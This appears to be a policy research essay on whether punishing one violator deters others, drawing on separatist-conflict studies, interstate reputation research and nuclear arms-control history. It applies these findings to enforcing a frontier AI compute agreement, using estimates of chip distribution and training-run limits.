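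Governments that refused one movement's demands were less likely to face a second or third movement. Exemplary enforcement is supposed to have this effect, but governments that refuse may also be stronger or more repressive, and either trait could discourage later movements by itself.

Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) applies the argument to Indonesia. On this account, the government fought in East Timor and Aceh to show the country's other minorities that they would suffer for trying to secede, rather than to keep sovereignty over those two territories.

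### A re-test with more movements

Sambanis and colleagues listed 464 movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. For roughly the period Walter studied, they count 450, while Walter's source lists 148. That source omits many peaceful movements, especially in rich democracies. About 55% of the movements it lists turned violent at some point, compared with 30% in the wider dataset.

The two sides also disagree about what governments conceded. Of the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no accommodation for 59%. Sambanis and colleagues found none for only 4%, or 16% when they counted only concessions that governments carried out almost in full. India, for example, created the states of Nagaland in 1963 and Tripura in 1972, but Walter recorded no concession to the Nagas or the Tripuris. Indonesia began a major decentralization in 1999 that included Aceh, but Walter recorded no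 concession there either.

These coding differences are enough to undermine the original result. Sambanis and colleagues kept Walter's 86 movements and her statistical model, but replaced her record of concessions with their own for the 35 movements where they had one. The effect of an extra ethnic group shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, or to −0.01 under the stricter rule, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing India from Walter's original data also halves the effect.

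The estimate of −0.04 isn't statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.04 it is still compatible with an effect as large as Walter's. A new random sample of 101 movements provides stronger evidence against Walter's result. In that sample, the estimated effect of an extra ethnic group is +0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with Walter's −0.10. Under the stricter rule the estimate is +0.08, which means that governments with more potential challengers conceded more. A year-by-year analysis also gives small positive estimates.

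Some of the new codings are debatable, though. Sambanis and colleagues count a 1977 agreement to reunite Cyprus as a concession to the Turkish Cypriots, although nobody implemented it. They also count Eritrea's independence, which came only after the overthrow of the Ethiopian ruler Mengistu. Russia offered Chechnya autonomy in 1992 and power-sharing in 1997, but fought a war there in between. A record of the most a government ever offered doesn't distinguish governments that conceded at once from those that fought first, and the reputational argument depends on that difference. The year-by-year analysis handles this better, but its results don't support Walter either.

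The number of ethnic groups may also be a poor measure of how many challengers a government worries about. Sambanis and colleagues suggest that governments care about precedent only when later challengers resemble the current one. Independence for Puerto Rico, an unincorporated territory, wouldn't necessarily encourage Texas to seek it. They also think governments weigh the cost of fighting now against the strength they will need later, as in Treisman's model. If precedent matters only among similar challengers, an enforcer of an AI agreement would have to consider which states see themselves as being in the violator's position, and there could be fewer of these than states able to break the agreement.

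### Concessions after fighting

Whether governments build reputations is a separate question from whether challengers pay attention to them. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, studied how ethnic groups reacted when their government made concessions to another group. Their data cover 723 groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. They looked for new armed conflicts over territory with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and assumed that a concession's influence halves every three years.

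Bormann and Savun found that just after one group gained autonomy, the odds that another would start a territorial war were nearly four times as high as without a concession. The increase came mainly from concessions that followed fighting. They detected no increase in later revolts when a government granted autonomy before any armed conflict, but that estimate is imprecise, and the evidence that the two kinds of concession differ is fairly weak.

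The reaction also depended on the observing group's political status. Among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of central power, seeing another group win autonomy by fighting raised the chance of revolt by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, but the effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Groups that already had autonomy or a place in the government showed no increase. Bormann and Savun found a similar pattern when a government gave rebels a share of central power, which raised the chance of revolt among excluded groups by almost two percentage points.

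India made both kinds of concession, with different results. In the 1950s Prime Minister Nehru redrew state boundaries for language movements, but dealt only with moderates who rejected violence. More groups then asked for autonomy, but they didn't organize armed revolts. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists, and violent movements spread across several northeastern states. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that the government negotiated "only with those groups that show their force."

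Bormann and Savun found that new revolts were less likely after rebel victories and more likely when the government had won the war and then granted autonomy anyway. This suggests that other groups were learning what fighting could get them. The results don't fit well with the simpler explanation that governments concede after wars they are too weak to win, and that other groups then attack because of that weakness.

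For an AI agreement, the finding suggests that imposing sanctions and then giving in could be worse for deterrence than never imposing them. But Bormann and Savun counted only armed revolts, and they acknowledge that peaceful concessions may prompt further demands. Potential violators of an AI agreement could respond to a lenient enforcer by cheating secretly, and nothing comparable appears in data on battle deaths.

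### Why the separatist studies disagree

Bormann and Savun's results are compatible with the work of Sambanis and colleagues. Challengers may learn from concessions, and governments may still make them because another year of war would be worse than the risk of a later revolt. In the earlier calculation, D, the value of preventing later violations, could be positive but too small to change the government's decision.

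Timing explains another disagreement. Erika Forsberg found that territorial concessions between 1989 and 2004 did not lead other groups to fight. Bormann and Savun find that autonomy concessions had their effect mostly before 1990, a period Forsberg's data barely cover, and that power-sharing had its effect entirely after 1990. They also point out that Forsberg combined groups with and without grievances, which would hide an effect confined to aggrieved groups. Dividing data by period, type of concession and type of group makes chance findings more likely, so the narrower results warrant more caution than the general one.

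Bormann and Savun's main model also gives Walter some support on the number of groups. In the model, a country with twice as many ethnic groups has about 80% lower odds that any particular group will start a territorial war. If the number of wars in a country did not depend on its number of groups, doubling the groups would only halve each one's risk. One would expect the extra reduction if groups thought that a government with a large audience was more likely to fight. It could also come from other differences between more and less diverse countries, such as how easily their groups can organize.

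### Backing down in disputes between states

Sovereign states resemble the parties to an AI agreement more than ethnic minorities do. Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple Audiences and Reputation Building in International Conflicts*, examined strategic rivalries from 1816 to 1999. They expected a state that had failed in past disputes and faced several rivals to start and escalate conflicts to repair its reputation, and their results support this. This finding is evidence that governments try to impress multiple audiences, though a state that has lost a dispute may also start another because it still wants what it failed to get.

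Repairing a reputation is worthwhile only if a bad one attracts challenges. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that it does, and that skeptics have looked for reputation in a way that makes it hard to find. Their statistical analysis uses a record of 2,332 threats, displays and uses of force between states from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They treated a state as having a bad reputation, which faded over ten years, if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it fought and won.

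| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Same comparison, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

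The increase among states that weren't involved in the earlier dispute matters most for exemplary enforcement, because its purpose is to influence other potential violators. The harm from a 60% increase depends on how likely violations were to begin with. In the earlier example, each later violation did $50 billion of harm and sanctions had a net cost of $70 billion. If backing down raised the chance of each later violation from 10% to 16%, avoiding that increase would be worth $3 billion per opportunity, and the enforcer would need 24 opportunities to break even. If the chance rose from 30% to 48%, the enforcer would need eight.

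With three potential violators and one opportunity each, neither is enough. The calculation assumes that the ratio from two centuries of military disputes would apply to AI, an assumption nobody has tested. It also assumes that each later violation does only $50 billion of harm.

Chamberlain, replying in War on the Rocks, doubted that the statistical tests capture reputation at all. A vulnerable state might often yield and often be challenged without anyone drawing conclusions about its resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capabilities, alliances, distance and how many disputes a state had recently been in. The effect also remains when they compare the same pair of states at different times, which removes any permanent difference between pairs. But a temporary weakness, such as an economic crisis or an unpopular government, could still produce both the retreat and the next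 challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also accept that a military victory might build a reputation for strength as easily as one for resolve.

### What leaders say when they judge a threat

Historians can look for the effects of reputation more directly, by reading what leaders said about their opponents. The political scientist Daryl Press did this for 1930s Europe and for US-Soviet relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials predicted an opponent's behavior from its record of backing down. He argues that leaders judge a threat by an opponent's current power and the interests it has at stake.

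Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past behavior may already have shaped leaders' estimates of those interests. Once a crisis begins, leaders focus on new information, such as troop movements and negotiating positions, and have no reason to mention the old incidents again. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, took Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as a sign that it would negotiate rather than fight. A study that began with the invasion would miss this reasoning.

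The reply is plausible, but it makes Press's explanation hard to distinguish from the reputational one, since any estimate of an opponent's interests could already reflect past lessons about its resolve. Those lessons can also be wrong. In the Falklands case, Argentina's leaders predicted from Britain's record that it wouldn't fight, but Britain sent a task force. An enforcer may therefore be unable to control what others conclude from its past, even when they pay attention to it.

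If Press is right, potential violators of an AI agreement would look mainly at the enforcer's current situation, such as how much it depends on their exports and how badly a violation would hurt it. Building a second source of a scarce component would then deter them more than punishing an earlier violator. If past actions also count, an enforcer would have reason to do both.

### Reputation across issues and adversaries

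The first violation of a frontier AI agreement would come before anyone had a record of enforcing one. Potential violators could judge the enforcer only by its conduct elsewhere, perhaps in disputes over trade or nuclear weapons.

The evidence from disputes between states suggests that a record of backing down carries over only weakly from one issue or region to another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that yielding over territory made new territorial challenges more than 15 times as likely. Yielding over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and they could not reliably distinguish it from zero. Ted Hopf, who studied Soviet views of American policy, reports that Soviet leaders did not draw conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American actions in peripheral regions. A state's reputation does seem to outlast its leaders. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's analysis,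 a country that had backed down attracted further challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in office.

Survey experiments can separate influences that occur together in history, because the researcher decides what each participant reads. Goldfien and McManus (2023) used conjoint experiments, which vary many details of a description at once, to test whether leaders' choices at home affect their reputations abroad. They found that many of these choices do, with some evidence that certain ones matter as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis. They expect the effect to be strongest when the issue is prominent and the stakes resemble those of an international crisis.

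An enforcer can therefore build a reputation before anyone breaks the agreement. A government that closed one of its own leading AI projects for exceeding the limit, despite lost income and investor protests, would show that it accepts economic losses to uphold the rules. Foreign governments might learn more about how it would handle an AI violation from this than from a tariff dispute. Repeatedly excusing its own companies, however, would weaken its threats abroad. Dilmé and Kolb add this kind of outside news to the chain-store game.

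*Dovish Reputation Theory*, a 2022 dissertation, argues that fighting can damage a country's reputation for resolve, because foreign observers notice when it has left the country tired of war. The evidence includes survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, as well as statistics on party manifestos and military disputes. The argument is compatible with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding about good reputations, because they counted only fights that ended in victory. Their finding doesn't cover sanctions that drag on for years, hurt the enforcer's own industries and never stop the violator. After such sanctions, observers might conclude that the enforcer wouldn't be resolute again.

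A reputation for resolve is also different from a reputation for keeping agreements. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that reputation does less to make states comply with treaties than many scholars believe, and that it works in more complicated ways. An enforcer that broke a trade treaty to punish a violator of the AI agreement would look resolute, but others might trust its promises less, including a promise to lift the sanctions once the violator complied. Goldfien, Tyler Pratt and Keren Yarhi-Milo have designed a survey experiment on how using force affects both reputations when a legal commitment authorizes or forbids it.

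### Contests that one success can end

None of these datasets contains a contest with only two or three challengers in which a single success would end the contest. Bormann and Savun left out states with only two ethnic groups, such as Rwanda and Burundi, because those states have no third group for a concession to influence. In larger countries, a successful separatist movement usually takes one region and leaves the government able to fight over the others.

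The breakup of the Soviet Union comes closer to a decisive loss, since it removed the government that all the movements were challenging. But that government had many rivals rather than a few, as the number of Soviet movements had risen from five in the early 1980s to as many as 68 in 1991. Sambanis and colleagues end a movement's record when its country dissolves, and start a new one if the group makes demands on the successor state. This is a sensible way to count movements, but it drops the defeated government from the analysis just when a decisive loss would matter. Studies of disputes between states have a similar gap, because a state that no longer exists can't be challenged again.

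Civil wars over control of the central government come closest to a winner-take-all contest, because a rebel group that wins replaces the enforcer. Bormann and Savun note that these wars usually involve one strong rebel group, often about as powerful as the government. They expected reputation to matter less in these wars, since few other groups would be strong enough to challenge the government. In their tests, concessions to one group made later wars over territory more likely, but not later wars over the central government.

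## Arms control agreements that few states could break

Nuclear arms control resembles a frontier AI agreement more closely than separatist wars do. Few states could build the weapons, some officials thought a single violation might decide a war, and the likely violators ranged from poor dictatorships to superpowers. This section compares four episodes by how many states could break the agreement, how decisive a violation would have been, what the responding states gave up, and what other states seem to have learned.

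### Sure punishment in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority had taken control of every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supplies to research on explosives. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, estimated that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. American officials worried mainly about one potential violator, the Soviet Union. They had reason to think a violation could be decisive, because there was no adequate defense against the bomb.

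Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offenses, including seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. Under his plan, no state could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he didn't want to spend that time debating what to do.

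Baruch's provision for automatic punishment went much further than the report on which he built his plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw that report, which relied on early warning and had no section on penalties. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) argues that if countries ran their own reactors and were policed only by inspectors, the ban itself would encourage secret cheating. The proposed international authority would therefore run the dangerous plants and spread them around the world. According to the report's chapter on the transition (Atomic Archive), seizing a plant would clearly signal warlike intent while other nations could still act.

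A study for the U.S. Congress, written about 25 years later, describes the argument between the two camps. The consultants who drafted the earlier report estimated that a state would need about a year after seizing a plant to build enough bombs to matter. One of them imagined a country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to throw out the authority's staff. The other members would then go to war with conventional weapons and attack the seized plant first. Baruch thought there might be only three months' warning. Lilienthal admitted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable.

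Acheson disagreed with Baruch because he thought punishing a great power meant war, whatever the treaty called it. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by the diplomat John Ross, records him explaining this in November 1946. Acheson said that small powers were not the problem, but that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would split into two blocs of roughly equal strength and there would be war. A government can punish an opium dealer, but no sheriff could arrest a state that broke the treaty. Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk", although he still wanted an enforcement system, as long as nobody relied on it too heavily.

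Baruch wanted a treaty to make the response certain, while the consultants wanted other states to have enough time to act in their own defense. Neither camp expected to deter the next violator by punishing one. Abolishing the veto would have removed one source of delay, but it wouldn't have made a war with the Soviet Union any less terrible. The United States was also asking other governments to believe in a commitment that it had recently refused to make. It had supported the veto when the UN was founded because it didn't want anyone else to order American forces into battle.

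The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before international control. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported its counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but the plan never took effect.

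The Baruch Plan might have failed even without its demand for sure punishment. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer thought this demand let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason", because the argument moved from atomic control to the balance of power in the UN. But the two sides also disagreed about when the United States would destroy its bombs. And according to documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

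Nobody tested the consultants' threat either. When the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, it broke no agreement. The United States responded by enlarging its arsenal and developing the hydrogen bomb, but did not go to war despite its large lead. A Soviet leader would have had some reason to doubt that a violation would lead to the war that Acheson and the consultants expected.

### Iklé's question about what follows detection

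Fifteen years after Baruch's speech, negotiators were still thinking mostly about how to catch violators. But in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider audience in a 1961 article, "After Detection, What?"

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes Iklé's distinction between two military responses to a violation. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by resuming the tests it banned. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé doubted that restoration would deter much, because the violator would think "heads you lose, tails we're even."

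Suppose a violation is worth $100 billion to a state that gets away with it, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it. If the injured side only restores the earlier balance, the violator has a 10% chance of gaining $100 billion and otherwise loses nothing, so it cheats. A penalty of just over $11 billion would deter it if detection always led to the penalty. But if there is only a 50% chance that the injured side will react to a detected violation, the penalty has to exceed $122 billion. Perfect inspection would lower that figure only to $100 billion.

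Iklé saw several reasons to expect a weak reaction. The injured government might care more about its long-term policies than about an evasion it could no longer prevent. World opinion wouldn't keep up the pressure, because "memory is so short." To deter violations, a government had to show that it would make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defense and risking a faster arms race. Showing this is close to having a reputation for resolve, although Iklé was thinking mainly of a single adversary, the Soviet Union. After a decisive violation, the injured government can't even restore the situation that existed before it.

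Roberts found that by 2001 governments had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with their own procedures for handling violations. But adding members to an agreement didn't always add states willing to enforce it. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because they didn't feel threatened. Allies had also come to distrust American evidence of cheating, and Roberts adds that disputing the evidence was often more convenient than joining in the punishment.

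### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 raised Iklé's question in practice. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Russia and other former Soviet republics inherited the Soviet Union's obligations, but only Russian and American compliance mattered much.

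In July 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defense launchers in Europe broke the treaty. The Obama administration relied mainly on diplomacy. In 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. At the end of that year the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own, a step the treaty allowed. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

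The violation was serious for Europe but not decisive. Both countries already had thousands of nuclear warheads that they could deliver by submarine, bomber or long-range missile. An extra class of missile made some targets easier to hit but left both sides able to retaliate.

The American response also required little sacrifice. Restricting exports to two arms companies did the United States almost no harm. Leaving the treaty let it build missiles for use in Asia, where China, which had never joined, had many of them. The United States therefore had reasons to withdraw that were unrelated to deterring anyone, so the withdrawal doesn't meet the definition of exemplary enforcement.

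Once Russia had broken the treaty, the United States was the only other member whose violation would have mattered, so there was hardly anyone left to deter. In an agreement between two powers, punishment can change what the violator does next or influence governments in other disputes, but there is no third member to learn from it. Withdrawal also ended the treaty, so Russia could no longer violate it.

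American withdrawal from the INF Treaty may have given Russia what it wanted. President Putin had complained as early as 2007 that the treaty bound only two countries while others were building intermediate-range missiles. If Russian leaders wanted to end the treaty without being blamed for it, American withdrawal was their best outcome. Aarne and Petrie's proposal to deter defection by threatening to abandon an AI agreement works only if the potential violator would rather keep the agreement than lose it.

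The weak response over INF may have made Russia more likely to defy other agreements. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. However, the war in Ukraine explains the suspension at least as well as the response over INF does.

The slow American response is the most worrying part of the INF record for anyone designing an AI agreement. The United States withdrew five years after it publicly accused Russia of a violation, and American intelligence officials believed that the tests had begun several years before the accusation. If breakout had taken months, as some models of AI races assume, it would have been complete long before the United States acted.

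### Miller's evidence on nuclear sanctions

Many more states could have built nuclear weapons than could have broken the INF Treaty, so researchers can look for patterns across them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) asked whether the threat of American sanctions keeps states from seeking nuclear weapons. The study combines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of US sanctions over nuclear programs, and adds case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

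The policy looks like a failure if judged by the sanctions that the United States actually imposed. Miller's later book, discussed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), found that sanctions stopped an ongoing program in only 3 of 22 cases (14%). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

Miller argues that this record leaves out the successes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws committing the United States to punish states that took certain steps toward a nuclear bomb, and the government began to impose sanctions regularly. After that, leaders with a lot to lose no longer started programs. Those who still did had little to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

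Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions keeps all 15 from starting a weapons program. The other five start one, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although the policy kept 16 of the 20 governments from getting nuclear weapons.

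The timing fits this account. Nearly a dozen states began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so in the decades after, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) found that after the new policy began, states that depended on the United States were less likely than others to pursue the bomb. Dependence here means trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. In the later book, the pattern held whether or not the analysis accounted for membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

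South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions to the rule that sanctions fail once a nuclear weapons program exists. Both started their programs before the United States made its threat of sanctions credible, so they hadn't expected to be punished. When the United States put pressure on them, they gave the programs up. The theory predicts this, because imposed sanctions should work mainly on governments that misjudged how likely or severe the sanctions would be.

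The reviewers offered other explanations. Julia Macdonald points out that exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same years to restrict sales, so some states may have held back because they could no longer buy what they needed. Andrew Coe argues that the Soviet Union was also restraining its own allies, and that the two superpowers in effect enforced the rule together. Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that a comparison of the years before and after 1976 could reflect the influence of the NPT, which entered into force in 1970. The strongest part of Miller's evidence is that dependence on the United States in particular mattered more after 1976, which none of these explanations easily accounts for.

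It's less clear that reputation produced the effect. A law can make a threat credible by requiring the president to punish violators, even if nobody remembers an earlier case. Regular punishment can also make a threat credible by setting an example, as in the chain-store game. The United States adopted both in the late 1970s, so comparing the periods before and after can't separate their effects.

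Jayita Sarkar doubts that the US policy could have been effective, because the United States made so many exceptions to it. These included fuel shipments to India under President Carter and years of ignoring Pakistan's program while Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. But if Miller's results are right, dependent states held back despite these exceptions, so the United States didn't have to enforce its policy consistently to deter them. They may have reasoned that Pakistan was getting special treatment they couldn't expect, or they may have looked only at what they themselves stood to lose.

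The United States could also threaten these states at little loss to itself, because much of what it threatened to withdraw was its own support. Miller's study is therefore good evidence that a sanctions threat can deter a limited set of states that depend on the sender. It doesn't test whether a government should accept a $70 billion loss to punish a state that can retaliate, and dependent states are the least able to retaliate.

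American officials believed that each new nuclear state would lead to more. In 1963 US intelligence thought India probably wouldn't start a weapons program if China tested a bomb. After China tested one in 1964, US intelligence put the chance of an Indian program at better than even. This kind of domino effect comes from fear of a neighbor and can happen even if no one doubts the enforcer's resolve. Coe thinks the effect was modest, since the United States stopped most other states even after six had acquired the bomb.

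### India, North Korea and Iran

The nuclear regime has treated similar conduct very differently. The three best-known cases also differ in whether the state had promised anything.

| | India | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT status when it acted | Never a member | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested in 2006 | Still a member when the United States bombed it in 2025 |
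| Main response | US sanctions in 1998, mostly gone by 2001; nuclear trade allowed from 2008 | UN sanctions from 2006; no attack | UN sanctions from 2006, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025, war in 2026 |
| Outcome | Keeps its weapons and trades freely | Keeps its weapons under sanctions | No known weapon |

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. It had always refused to join the NPT, so it broke no promise under the treaty, but American law still required sanctions, and President Clinton imposed them within days. That law was about as close to Baruch's automatic punishment as a real policy has come, and it didn't deter India, which knew about it when it tested.

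U.S. punishment of India did not deter Pakistan, which was also outside the NPT and tested its own devices about two weeks later. Pakistan had an unusually strong motive to follow because its main enemy had just tested nuclear weapons. The case shows that punishing one violator may do little to deter others when they have much to gain by following it, though not that such punishment never works. Congress also weakened the penalties within about two months, exempting credits for farm exports because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan.

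President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology, even though India kept its weapons. Pakistan got no such exemption. It had a worse record of spreading nuclear technology, and it was a less valuable partner against China.

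North Korea promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT in 1985, but in the early 1990s inspectors found that it had not declared all its plutonium. It threatened to leave the treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear program. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important role in securing the agreement. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next year and tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017.

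War with North Korea would have been very destructive even before it had nuclear weapons, since its artillery could reach Seoul. China, its main trading partner, could also weaken the effect of any sanctions. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, an attack also risked nuclear retaliation. The United States and its partners kept adding sanctions but didn't use force.

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that it had broken its inspection obligations, and UN sanctions followed in 2006. Broad American and European sanctions later sharply reduced its oil sales. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits that lengthened the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The American consultants had hoped for roughly that much warning in 1946.

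The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond those limits. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three of them. UN sanctions returned that September, and a wider war between the United States and Iran followed in 2026. In September 2026, as world leaders met at the UN, diplomacy over the war was still under way and oil was trading near $100 a barrel. Enforcement against a middle power with no nuclear weapons had become very expensive.

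### Two readings of the nuclear record

On one reading, each of these responses shaped what other states did next. Kaplow (2014) offers the most systematic support for this. Using data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime, he finds strong evidence that an institution's track record influences whether states comply with it later. But in his theory, the track record matters because states want reciprocity. A government may give up on a treaty because other members are cheating, even if it has no doubts about the enforcer's resolve.

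American leaders have acted as if other states were watching. Declassified documents show that they sometimes concealed a nuclear violation when they thought it was irreversible and would lead other states to break the rules too. When they thought they could still stop the violator, they shared what they knew so that other states would join in punishing it. This is evidence of what American leaders believed about other states, which may have cared less than those leaders feared.

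States may also have learned a lesson that the enforcer did not want them to learn. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions, like the threats that Cebul and colleagues studied, need believable assurances to work, and that American treatment of Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea has undermined those assurances. After NATO bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been wrong to disarm. A government that compares North Korea with Iran in 2026 might conclude that the United States is willing to fight over nuclear weapons, and decide not to start a program. It might equally conclude that the dangerous period comes just before the first nuclear test, and decide to move faster and more secretly.

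The other reading explains these outcomes by each state's circumstances, without any learning from earlier cases. India was large, friendly and useful against China, so the United States had little reason to punish it. North Korea depended on China and could devastate South Korea. Iran had fewer protectors, depended on selling oil, and hadn't yet built a nuclear weapon, which would have protected it. Someone who knew these facts but not how the United States had treated earlier violators could have predicted much of what happened. On this view, the punishing state's leverage matters more than its record of punishing violators, and Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals in future.

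Treisman argues that when an enforcer spares a nuclear-armed state, this is little evidence of how it will treat weaker ones. The later US bombing of Iran fits that argument. Iran's leaders may have understood the point and still underestimated the danger, or they may have judged that giving up enrichment would only invite further demands.

The second reading seems to explain more of the differences in treatment, but three cases are too few to settle the matter. India, North Korea and Iran differ in treaty status, allies, geography, wealth and how close each was to a weapon when the enforcer had to decide, so they could support almost any theory. These cases are also famous because deterrence failed or nearly failed, which is the same bias that Miller found in the record of imposed sanctions. The best evidence for exemplary enforcement would be a government that dropped the idea of a bomb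 after watching what happened to Iran, but such a government would have good reason to keep that decision secret.

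## Which states could break a frontier AI agreement

Training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and most of these are in the United States. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI derived these figures mainly from customs records. Using the same data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

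China's total AI computing power is hard to estimate. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had by then brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

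### Two states, or perhaps a dozen

The number of states that could break an agreement depends on where it limits the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits that existing proposals would put on the total calculations in a single run. The table converts each limit into the number of H100 chips needed to reach it, assuming that each chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second (about 40% of its peak) and that the run lasts 100 days.

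| Limit on one training run (calculations) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 |

Hundreds of companies and universities could exceed the lowest limit, but for now that wouldn't matter much. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ calculations by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A state that wants to surpass today's best models needs something closer to the bottom row.

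That is roughly 1.4% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The United States and China both have far more. About 18% of the computing power added since 2022 went to other countries, so several of them may also have enough chips on their territory.

A government may be unable to use the AI chips on its territory. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might have to seize a data center from its American owner and run it without the owner's engineers. Liu and Turobov (2026) make the point more generally in *AI supply chain country report*: a government doesn't necessarily control the plants and firms based in its country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

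Frontier developers are concentrated in the same two countries. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, though France has Mistral. A lack of electricity isn't what keeps other countries out. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a one-gigawatt site would use about 3% of Britain's generating capacity and less than 2% of France's.

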